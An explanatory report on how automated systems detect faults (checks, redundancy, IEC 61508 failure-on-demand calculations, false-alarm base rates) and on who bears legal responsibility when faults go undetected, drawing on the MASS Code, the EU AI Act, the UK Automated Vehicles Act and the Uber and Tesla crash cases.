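A machine detects a fault by comparing a measurement with something else, such as a fixed limit, a second sensor, a clock or a calculation of what the measurement should be. A car, for example, can check its radar against a camera. Giving the machine responsibility for detecting a fault therefore works only if an engineer has supplied a comparison whose result the fault would change.

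### Listing faults in advance

Engineers often begin with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They go through the system part by part, write down how each part can fail, trace the effects on the rest of the system, and note what would reveal the failure. For the water tank, some of the entries might be:

| Fault | Effect | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The wire to the level sensor breaks | The controller has no reading | The signal falls outside the sensor's range |
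| The level sensor sticks at 2 metres | The pump no longer responds to the level | The flows in and out don't match the reading |
| The control program freezes | The pump stays at its last speed | The program stops resetting a timer |
| The emergency shut-off valve rusts open | None, until the tank is about to overflow | Someone closes the valve on purpose |

An FMEA starts from the parts and works up, but engineers can also start from an accident and work down to the measurements that would warn of it. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (March 2026) describe a process that combines both approaches for Level 4 cars. The process is meant to get engineering teams to agree on performance indicators, which are measures of how well part of a vehicle is working.

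In one example, safety engineers start with a car that fails to detect a pedestrian at a crossing. They want to monitor the probability of a missed pedestrian, but the car can't measure that directly. The specialists who built the detection function therefore suggest substitutes, such as the detection software's uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. They also work upwards from failures they know about, such as low sun dazzling the camera, a plastic bag covering the lens or a part overheating.

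A coordinator logs each proposed indicator with its unit and range of possible values, and merges duplicates. System architects then check whether the vehicle can supply each indicator in time and in a usable form. If it can't, and nobody finds a substitute, the vehicle will run without that information.

Schubert and colleagues used the process in a German research project with around 40 institutions. They report that it had often been unclear who was responsible for specifying indicators, and that separate roles helped. This is the engineers' own account, and they did not compare their teams with others or count the faults the vehicles later detected. They also left out the thresholds at which an indicator should count as a sign of trouble, which largely determine how many faults a car misses and how many false alarms it raises.

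### Checks that run all the time

A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible. If the tank's floor covers one square metre and the pump delivers at most 15 litres a minute, the level can't rise by more than 1.5 centimetres a minute, so a reading that jumps 20 centimetres in a second must be wrong. A sensor stuck at 2 metres passes this check, because a steady level is physically possible.

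A watchdog timer detects when a program has stopped. The program has to reset the timer regularly, for example every tenth of a second. If the program misses a reset, the timer restarts it or switches the equipment to a safe state. Schubert and colleagues suggest a similar "heartbeat" check on separate hardware, since a processor that has failed completely can't report its own failure. Neither check detects a program that sends its signal on time but calculates the wrong pump speed.

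Redundant channels do the same job side by side. With two level sensors, the controller can detect a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. With three, it can take a vote, so readings of 2.00, 1.71 and 1.70 metres point to a fault in the first sensor. The voting rule also affects false alarms. If either of two sensors can shut the plant down, one faulty sensor can stop production unnecessarily. If two out of three have to agree, a single faulty sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

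The controller can also compare its readings with a model of how the tank should behave. Water that goes in has to come out or raise the level, so the controller can calculate how much is unaccounted for:

missing flow = q_pump − q_out − A · dh/dt

If the pump runs at 13 litres a minute, the plant draws 10 and the level stays steady, 3 litres a minute are missing. This is the size of the leak, which couldn't be seen from the level reading. In the case of the stuck level sensor, 10 litres a minute enter the tank and 12 leave, so the missing flow is −2. Water can't appear from nowhere, so at least one of the instruments must be wrong.

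This check is powerful but doesn't fully diagnose the fault. A missing flow of 3 could be a leak or a flow meter that reads too low. Meters are also slightly inaccurate, so the engineer has to allow some discrepancy before the alarm sounds. With an allowance of 0.5 litres a minute, a leak of 0.3 could continue indefinitely.

### Proof tests and functional safety

None of these checks would find the rusted shut-off valve, because the valve does nothing until an emergency. A technician has to close it and see whether the flow stops. Engineers call this a proof test, and the interval between tests determines how long a hidden failure can last.

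IEC 61508, a functional safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, provides measures for this. Functional safety is safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable systems working correctly. The second edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

A dangerous failure is one that would stop a safety function from working when needed. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures, weighted by how often they occur, that automatic checks detect. If λ_D is the rate of all dangerous failures, the rate of undetected ones is

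λ_DU = (1 − DC) × λ_D

For safety functions needed no more than about once a year, engineers calculate the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function won't work when needed. For functions needed more often or continuously, they use failures per hour, as *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains.

For a single channel, which here means everything from the sensor to the valve, the formula is the one given earlier for a detector that fails silently between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive it. If failures occur at a constant rate, the probability that a hidden failure has occurred by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λ_DU·t), or roughly λ_DU × t when this is small. It grows from zero just after one test to λ_DU × T just before the next, so its average is about

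λ_DU × T / 2

Suppose the channel has 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, no diagnostics and a yearly test (every 8,760 hours). Its average probability of failure on demand is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 8.8 × 10⁻³, which is equivalent to about 77 hours a year without protection. With 90% diagnostic coverage, the rate of undetected dangerous failures (λ_DU) falls to 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, and the average probability falls to about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, or just under 8 hours a year.

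The formula ignores repair time, which matters if the plant keeps running while the safety function is unavailable. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an undersea well valve that takes a month to repair. At 8 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, repair time alone adds 5.8 × 10⁻³ to the probability. Detecting a failure automatically is worth much less if nobody then repairs it or stops the plant.

The calculation also assumes that a proof test finds every hidden failure. Suppose the yearly test of the channel without diagnostics finds only 90% of them, and the rest remain until someone replaces the equipment after 20 years. The average then nearly triples, from 8.8 × 10⁻³ to about 2.5 × 10⁻². A technician who tests the electronics but never closes the valve could easily miss 10% of the hidden failures.

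Diagnostic coverage has a similar weakness. Engineers usually estimate it from a list of failures, so the estimate leaves out any failure that nobody listed. If the channel with 90% coverage also had 5 × 10⁻⁷ unlisted dangerous failures an hour, and the automatic checks found none of them, its true coverage would be 72% and its probability of failure on demand would be 3.5 times as high as calculated.

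A plant can't easily correct such estimates from its own records. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour would pass about 56 yearly tests before it failed one. A plant with 25 of them would find a failure only about once every two years.

### Why people ignore alarms

Like the leak alarm described earlier, an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it sounds if the fault is rare. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal checks. In 100,000 checks:

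| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 100 | 99 |
| No fault | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. If the machine runs a check every minute, its operator will hear about 14 false alarms a day. An operator who starts to ignore the alarms is responding sensibly to experience, but may then ignore a real one.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because this one already catches nearly every fault. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of normal checks would make about half of the alarms real. Another option is to raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. If their mistakes are independent, this would catch 98 of the 100 faults and raise about 10 false alarms, so about 91% of alarms would be real. But if the same fog confuses both detectors, the second helps much less.

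### The FAA's rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has design rules on fault management and false alarms for the systems it buys and runs, such as those for air traffic control. The rules do not apply to aircraft like the 737 MAX. *Automation*, a chapter of the FAA's 2003 design standard, divides fault management into detection, diagnosis, prognosis (working out how the fault will develop) and compensation.

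The rules require designers to make automation failures "unambiguously obvious" to the user. Essential computer equipment must test itself when it starts up and whenever the operator asks, and fault detection must identify which component has failed. Automation that has run without incident for a long time should show that it is still monitoring, so that users know it hasn't failed. When one fault sets off a series of alarms, the system should identify the first alarm, which often points to the cause.

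The rules on false alarms are weaker. The FAA says false alarms should not be so frequent that users mistrust the system, but it sets no limit. It also recommends telling users that false alarms are inevitable when the fault is rare. After ten false alarms, an operator who knows that about one alarm in 11 is real may be more willing to keep checking than one who expected every alarm to be real.

The two sets of rules partly conflict. A designer who wants to announce every failure early will choose a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. The FAA lets the designer decide how to balance early warning against false alarms, which is reasonable because a missed fault does far more harm in some systems than in others. Designers also need to consider alarms together. In separate guidance for cockpits, the FAA (2013) warns that the number of audible alerts may be unacceptable even if each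 one follows the design philosophy.

The latest edition of the standard is Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016). In *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021) proposed a new automation chapter with a section on "graceful degradation", which means a system should lose performance in a controlled way and recover. They list internal monitoring, in which a system checks itself, and external monitoring by an independent system. They also want automation to indicate when it is relying on backup data, a warning the crew of the *Royal Majesty* needed.

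Cardosi and colleagues left the false-alarm rules to separate guidance on alarms. This may be tidier, but a designer who read only the new chapter would learn that systems must announce failures without seeing the warning against announcing too many.

### A robot that leaves detection to its operator

Engineers sometimes improve a machine's response to faults and leave most of the detection to a person. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, in which a robot arm tightens a bolt on a pipe clamp. The operator checks the result of each step on a screen before allowing the robot to start the next one. The operator can also stop the robot and steer it by hand, using a device that lets them feel the forces on the arm.

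In one trial, the researchers gave the robot a bolt position that was wrong by about 4 centimetres. They assumed that the operator missed the error when checking that step and noticed it on the camera only when the robot was moving towards the wrong place. The operator then stopped the robot, took over and guided it to the bolt.

The trial shows that a person can recover from this fault after noticing it. It does not show how often a person would notice, because the researchers decided in advance when the operator would miss or see the error. They state that they did not validate automatic detection, but in the abstract they report "improved fault detection capabilities", which the trial did not measure.

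One experienced operator, controlling the robot manually, tightened the bolt in 19 of 20 attempts. In the other attempt, the robot collided with itself and the operator did not notice, although the screen showed the robot's full posture. The operator was probably watching the bolt.

Takeovers lasted 3 to 10 seconds in these attempts. Cardosi and colleagues advise designers to treat response times from simulations as the best case and to allow more time when a function is time-critical. That caution seems sensible here because the operator was trained and knew a takeover was coming.

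The robot could also make one fault less harmful without detecting it. In half of 40 attempts to fit the tool onto a misaligned bolt, the robot used a controller that yields when it meets resistance, which cut the average peak force from 163 to 50 newtons. The safety stop triggered in every attempt with the rigid controller and in none with the yielding one. The yielding controller is clearly safer, but the misalignment no longer triggers a stop that would alert the operator. The tank controller that pumps harder also removes one sign of the fault it compensates for.

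A machine that detects its own fault may still need a person to deal with it. Pagliara and colleagues describe another group's bolting system that recognised five kinds of failure without error in tests on real parts, but for four of them it could only call for human help.

### What the methods miss

Redundancy protects against independent failures, but a common-cause fault affects several channels at once. Three identical level sensors can clog with the same sludge, or one technician can calibrate all three wrongly. The sensors then agree, so majority voting accepts the wrong reading.

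Even a small share of common-cause failures can cancel most of the benefit of voting. With 2 × 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures an hour in each channel and a yearly test, three independent channels with two-out-of-three voting have an average probability of failure on demand of about (λ_DU × T)², or 3.1 × 10⁻⁴. This is 28 times better than one channel. If 10% of the failures disable all three channels together, the figure becomes

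(0.9 × λ_DU × T)² + 0.1 × λ_DU × T / 2 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

The three channels are now only about eight times better than one, and common causes account for 78% of the risk. In a similar example from Lundteigen and Rausand, with half the failure rate, the share is about 87%. Common causes make up a larger share of the risk when sensors are more reliable, because the chance of two independent failures falls with the square of the failure rate. Using different kinds of sensor, such as a float and a pressure gauge, usually helps more than adding a fourth of the same kind.

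A specification error is a mistake in what engineers asked the machine to do. Self-checks can't find it, because they test only whether the machine is working as specified. On the 737 MAX, MCAS followed its specification when it acted on a single faulty sensor. The bolting robot has a milder version of this problem. Its operator judges the finished joint by the torque and the camera image, so a joint could pass both checks and still leak.

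Such errors are common in investigated incidents. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44%, compared with 15% for design and implementation and 15% for operation and maintenance. Changes made after the system entered service caused another 20%. The analysis dates from 1995 and covers few incidents, so the exact percentages may not apply to modern systems, though HSE maintains that the lessons do.

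Machines can also meet conditions that their designers never considered. In *Three laws good*, Cook, Simpson and colleagues cite the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996. Its engineers had reused software that worked on the Ariane 4, but the new rocket's different flight path produced a number too large for the software to convert. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way, so it gave no protection. An FMEA that listed only broken parts would have missed this fault, because no part was broken.

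Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. If a ship or aircraft has four control surfaces, each either working or failed, the steering software must handle 16 combinations. With ten surfaces there are 1,024, not counting variations in weather or speed. Cook and colleagues argue that the cost of this testing is one reason designers automate the easier cases and leave the operator with those that are too difficult or expensive to analyse.

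## Who answers in law when a fault goes undetected?

When the machine's checks and the operator both miss a fault, a court or regulator may have to decide who is responsible for the harm. Current rules differ widely. A ship's master stays responsible even when ashore. In Britain, responsibility will pass from the driver to a company when the car drives itself. The EU divides the duties between the organisation that supplies an AI system and the one that uses it.

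"Responsible" can mean having a duty to keep a system safe, having to account for what went wrong, or having to pay damages or face punishment. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, separates these meanings because a different party can be responsible in each sense. For example, a master may have had the duty to avoid a collision, while an insurer pays for the damage.

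### A ship's master on shore

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory. IMO (2026) expects a binding version to follow by July 2030 and enter into force in January 2032.

Under the code, a human master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, however much of the work is automatic. The master can work from a remote operations centre but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.

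The code also covers what these people need to catch a fault. Crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it. They should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control. The override for the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. Each automatic system should detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for, and operators should get an alert when equipment fails or a backup is lost.

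Under one provision, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the task. This is more than the evidence suggests people can do, especially when they have watched a reliable system for months or have five other ships to look after.

Working from a draft, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction between calling a function autonomous and requiring human oversight of it (*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*). In principle, though, a function can run without help and still have a supervisor.

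Suppose a ship's radar slowly loses range and its self-test doesn't detect the problem. The master, who is ashore, sees no vessels on the display, and the ship hits a fishing boat. The master was responsible for safe operation but didn't have the information a master should have under the code. Leite Neves da Luz calls this a "capability gap", meaning that someone has a responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to carry it out.

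The code does not settle who would compensate the fishing crew or face charges. Under the code, software should be auditable and traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it, and the ship's systems should keep their logs for at least 30 days. An investigator could therefore trace the missed fault to a particular company, but the victims would need another law to claim compensation from that company.

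According to Kasimatis in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, one question still open is how responsibility will be divided in practice between ship, master and remote centre. Kasimatis writes for DNV, a company that certifies ships, and so will have to apply the code.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Four duties on "high-risk" systems bear on undetected faults:

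| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and transparency | Provider | Make the output interpretable; state the system's accuracy, limits and known risks |
| Design for human oversight | Provider | Enable the people overseeing the system to spot anomalies, override it and stop it |
| Monitoring in use | Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign trained people with authority to intervene; suspend use and report if a risk appears |
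| Monitoring after sale | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life; report serious incidents |

Companies do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are largely exempt until someone changes their design significantly.

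The Act also covers only some of this report's cases. It leaves cars, aircraft, marine equipment and trains mostly to their own legislation, to which the EU is supposed to add similar requirements. The 2026 amendment did much the same for machinery, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The Act would cover a learning system that acts as a safety component in the electricity supply, but probably not the tank's PI controller, because people wrote all of the controller's rules and it infers nothing.

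The person at the screen has no duty of their own under these four provisions, which makes their position quite different from that of a ship's master. The deployer has to choose someone competent, train them and give them authority. If that person misses a fault, the regulator can ask whether the provider made the fault detectable and whether the deployer gave its staff a fair chance of noticing it. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

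The weak point is again the assumption that oversight works. Providers must design their systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. But awareness does little to prevent over-reliance, since people who used the Recommender knew it could be wrong and still accepted much of its wrong advice.

Other laws govern compensation. A new EU directive on product liability covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove a defect but not negligence, and a court must presume the defect if the victim shows that the product failed mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. A provider that ignored the AI Act's design duties could therefore find it harder to defend against a later claim.

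### A company in place of the driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in moving responsibility away from the person in the vehicle. Before the government authorises a car as self-driving, a company has to take general responsibility for how it drives. The safety standard must require the car to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers.

While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving. This immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out.

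This largely closes the gap that the J3016 roles left for a tilted radar in a Level 3 car. If the car does not detect the fault, it never issues a takeover request, so the user keeps the immunity and the company is responsible for the car's driving. But the user is still responsible for matters such as insurance and roadworthiness. Someone who knocked the bumper in a car park and drove on without having it checked might therefore still be held responsible.

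The company does not take on the driver's criminal liability, so nobody can convict it of careless driving, but the regulator can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. It is a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. An earlier Act, from 2018, makes the insurer compensate the victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The insurer can limit what it pays a policyholder who failed to install a software update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

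In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Until then, British drivers remain responsible in the ordinary way, and no court has applied the Act's division of blame.

UN vehicle regulations deal with the same problem earlier, when a manufacturer applies for approval. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision, and since 2023 it has allowed them at up to 130 km/h. These systems must check themselves for failures and confirm that they are performing properly. The regulation gives the example of checking that, since the car started, the sensors have detected at least one object at their full declared range, a check the tilted radar would fail.

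If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must stop itself, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. Drivers often need much longer than that to recover from another task.

A separate regulation, number 171, has covered driver assistance since 2024 and requires the car to monitor whether the driver is still engaged. UN regulators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, which they aimed to adopt in June 2026. It would require manufacturers to make a documented case that the vehicle is safe and to keep monitoring it in service. These regulations determine which vehicles may go on sale in the countries that apply them, but not who pays after a crash. The United States, where the two best-known court cases took place, doesn't apply them.

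### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argues, public accounts emphasised the operators' errors over the design of the systems that had confused them.

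Elish describes a pattern in a few famous accidents, so her work can't show how common it is. Her claim also needs separate tests of whether the operator gets most of the blame and whether the operator had too little control to deserve it.

In March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

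Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving. To avoid braking for false alarms, that software waited one second after it recognised an emergency. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Vasquez was looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash. Investigators concluded that she had been watching her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. They named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

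Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

The first part of Elish's claim fits this case well, but the second fits only partly. Vasquez could have braked at any moment, and watching the road was her job. But she had no say in the software, the disabled brakes or the decision to have her work alone, and it was predictable that someone doing that job would stop paying attention. She may have deserved the blame she received, but it was only part of the blame that the NTSB had found.

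### The verdict against Tesla

A civil jury can divide the fault, which the Arizona prosecution did not do. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was responsible for supervising it. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

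According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the parties did not dispute that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, or that it neither warned McGee nor applied its emergency brakes.

McGee's failings were just as clear. He could see the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at his speed. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit. He admitted he knew it was his job to react to stop signs, and both sides agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

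Tesla also had evidence that he was not supervising properly. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. Tesla recorded all this but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system. An engineer who relies on a driver as the backup should treat 23 strikeouts as a sign that the backup has failed, and only Tesla could see such failures across all its drivers.

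The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for and made sure that drivers paid attention. Tesla answered that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car in 2019 would have prevented it. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

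The damages came to far more than a third of the victims' losses:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for both victims, before dividing the fault | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | About $243 million |

McGee was not a defendant because he had settled with the plaintiffs. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most US states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, cleared the company. The same division of fault can therefore cost a manufacturer $243 million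 or nothing, depending on whether the victim was a bystander or the driver.

The verdict may not survive appeal. The trial judge upheld it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states have asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

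The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That would reduce the total award to about $170 million. The brief also cites *Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over Autopilot, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it.

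The plaintiffs maintain that Autopilot's defects contributed to the crash and that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The case was still before the court in November, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

The result only partly supports Elish's claim. The nearest human got most of the blame, but he had a great deal of control and had misused it. The company was also found partly at fault, and its share of the damages was larger than its share of the fault. One prosecution and one verdict can't establish a trend, but they suggest that operators face the most legal risk when a court considers only their conduct.

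### The case for one accountable person

There is a good argument for naming one person anyway. If five parties share a duty, each may assume that another is doing it. A coastguard who sees a ship heading for the rocks needs one person to call, and that person must be able to give orders without first consulting the others. The Nautical Institute's *MASS* defends the role of master on these grounds, describing someone with overriding authority and the tools to take over in an emergency, even if the ship normally needs little from them.

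Accountability can also give people power over the design. A master who will answer for a collision has a strong reason to refuse to sail with a faulty radar, and the shipowner has to take the refusal seriously. In the Arizona case, by contrast, Vasquez answered for the crash but was in no position to insist on a second person in the car.

This argument supports having one accountable party for each duty, but that party need not be the person closest to the machine. The UK Act also makes one party accountable. That party is the company, because it can inspect the software, compare thousands of cars and correct a fault in all of them. It is reasonable to hold a ship's master accountable for deciding whether to sail in a storm, but the master is a poor choice to answer for an error in the collision-avoidance software, since no amount of care on the bridge would reveal it.

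### Can a display shift the blame to the operator?

Transparency could make the crumple zone worse. If a display showed the operator some sign of trouble, the manufacturer can argue that the operator was told and failed to act. Tesla's defence relied partly on this argument. Its manual warned drivers to stay attentive, and a message each time they switched on the steering function told them to keep their hands on the wheel.

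The court did not accept that publishing a warning is always enough. The manual's warnings seemed unambiguous, but the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers went to trial partly on the theory that the warnings were inadequate "due to their inaccessibility" (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial*, 2025). Stempel (2025) adds that drivers might have found it hard to extract the risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen. The Chamber of Commerce replies that manufacturers have no duty to warn of obvious dangers, and that people who see too many warnings learn to ignore them all. The second point is sound, but it is also a reason not to treat each extra warning as a defence.

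The timing and content of McGee's alerts matter more than their number. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a visual alert that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. This alert was accurate and relevant, and it is Tesla's best evidence on this point, but it was about a general limit of the system, not a junction or a parked car. The next visual alert came 1.65 seconds before the impact, when Autopilot switched itself off. The car covered about 46 metres in that time. Even if McGee had braked instantly, at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 55 metres to stop.

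A fair test would therefore be whether the display gave the operator evidence of this particular failure, early enough to act on and in a form that people in that job usually notice. Manufacturers are most likely to dispute the last condition. If attentive people often overlook the evidence on a screen, as they did with the Recommender, a designer can predict that operators will overlook it too. Florida's test for a defective product already covers "reasonably foreseeable" use as well as intended use, so a court there could consider such results.

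By this test, an operator who silenced a clear alarm and went back to watching a film would deserve most of the blame. A navigator who missed one slightly wrong number among 40 correct ones on a display would deserve very little, though a lawyer could truthfully say that the number had been on the screen.

Records can also protect the operator. The strongest evidence against Tesla came from the car's own data, which showed that the car had detected the Tahoe and given no warning. But the manufacturer often controls such data, and Marquette Law School notes suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted some of it. Under the maritime code, logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the automation's decisions and available to investigators on request. An operator accused of missing a warning would need the same access to check whether the system had given one.

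## Does the argument hold for machine learning and AI agents?

When a machine has learned its behaviour from data, there may be no readable logic to display, so the argument for transparency is weaker. Such a machine can also be wrong when nothing in it is broken, which strengthens the argument for assigning responsibility for detecting faults.

A plant could use a camera and a neural network to watch for fire during welding, a job usually done by a person. Engineers train the network on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting millions of numbers in it until it labels nearly all the pictures correctly. The tank's PI controller has two constants, and an operator could learn what each does. But an engineer could print all of the network's numbers and still not find a rule such as "sound the alarm if smoke covers 2% of the picture".

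One night, steam drifts in front of a small fire. None of the training pictures showed steam, and the network rates the scene as safe. The camera is clean, the program is running on time and every calculation is correct, so self-tests find no fault and a technician has no part to replace. One could call the missing pictures a defect, but inspecting the equipment would not reveal it.

### Explanations made afterwards

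Skraaning and colleagues describe two ways to make a learned system understandable. Developers can choose a model simple enough to read, or build an opaque one and explain its outputs afterwards. The explanation might be a simpler model that imitates the original, a ranking of the inputs that influenced the output most, or a picture such as a heatmap. These methods began as tools for developers, who have more time to study the explanations than an operator does.

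Such an explanation is an inference about the system, whereas the pump speed on the tank's display is a measurement. If a simple rule agrees with the fire detector on 97% of pictures, an operator who learns the rule will usually predict the detector's output correctly, but the other 3% could include every fire the detector misses.

Language models can also explain their output in fluent prose. Dykstra (2026) warns in *Accountable partial understanding* that these explanations may be incomplete or may not match the process that produced the output. They also tend to sound about equally confident whether or not they are well founded. A colleague's hesitation gives a supervisor a reason to check, but supervisors of current AI systems often lack that signal.

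### Full, attainable and minimal comprehension

Skraaning and colleagues expect operators' understanding of future automation to be full, attainable or minimal, matching their glass, translucent and black boxes. For three versions of the fire watch, this might mean:

| Comprehension | What the operator knows | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The alarm sounds when a heat sensor stays above 80 °C for five seconds | Predict that it will miss a smouldering cable, and watch the cables |
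| Attainable | A heatmap shows which part of the picture set off the alarm | See that the detector reacted to an orange jacket, and dismiss the alarm |
| Minimal | Whether the alarm is sounding | Go and look |

The understanding an operator can attain is more useful for false alarms than for missed fires. An alarm prompts the operator to look at the heatmap, but nothing prompts them to look when the detector misses a fire.

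Requiring that automation be fully understood could rule out the most capable systems, which have so far tended to be the hardest to understand. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that if the nuclear industry is willing to accept opaque automation, it might begin with systems that only support the operator. That seems sensible, provided the operator has another way to judge the advice.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

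Explanations add little to the accuracy of people who already have the AI's advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people classified things and were either right or wrong. Haag measured the effect as a standardised difference:

d = (average accuracy with explained advice − average accuracy without it) / standard deviation

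| Comparison | Participants | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Explained advice against advice alone, without studies at high risk of bias | Fewer | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is a gain of about five points and an effect of 0.09 is a gain of about one. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

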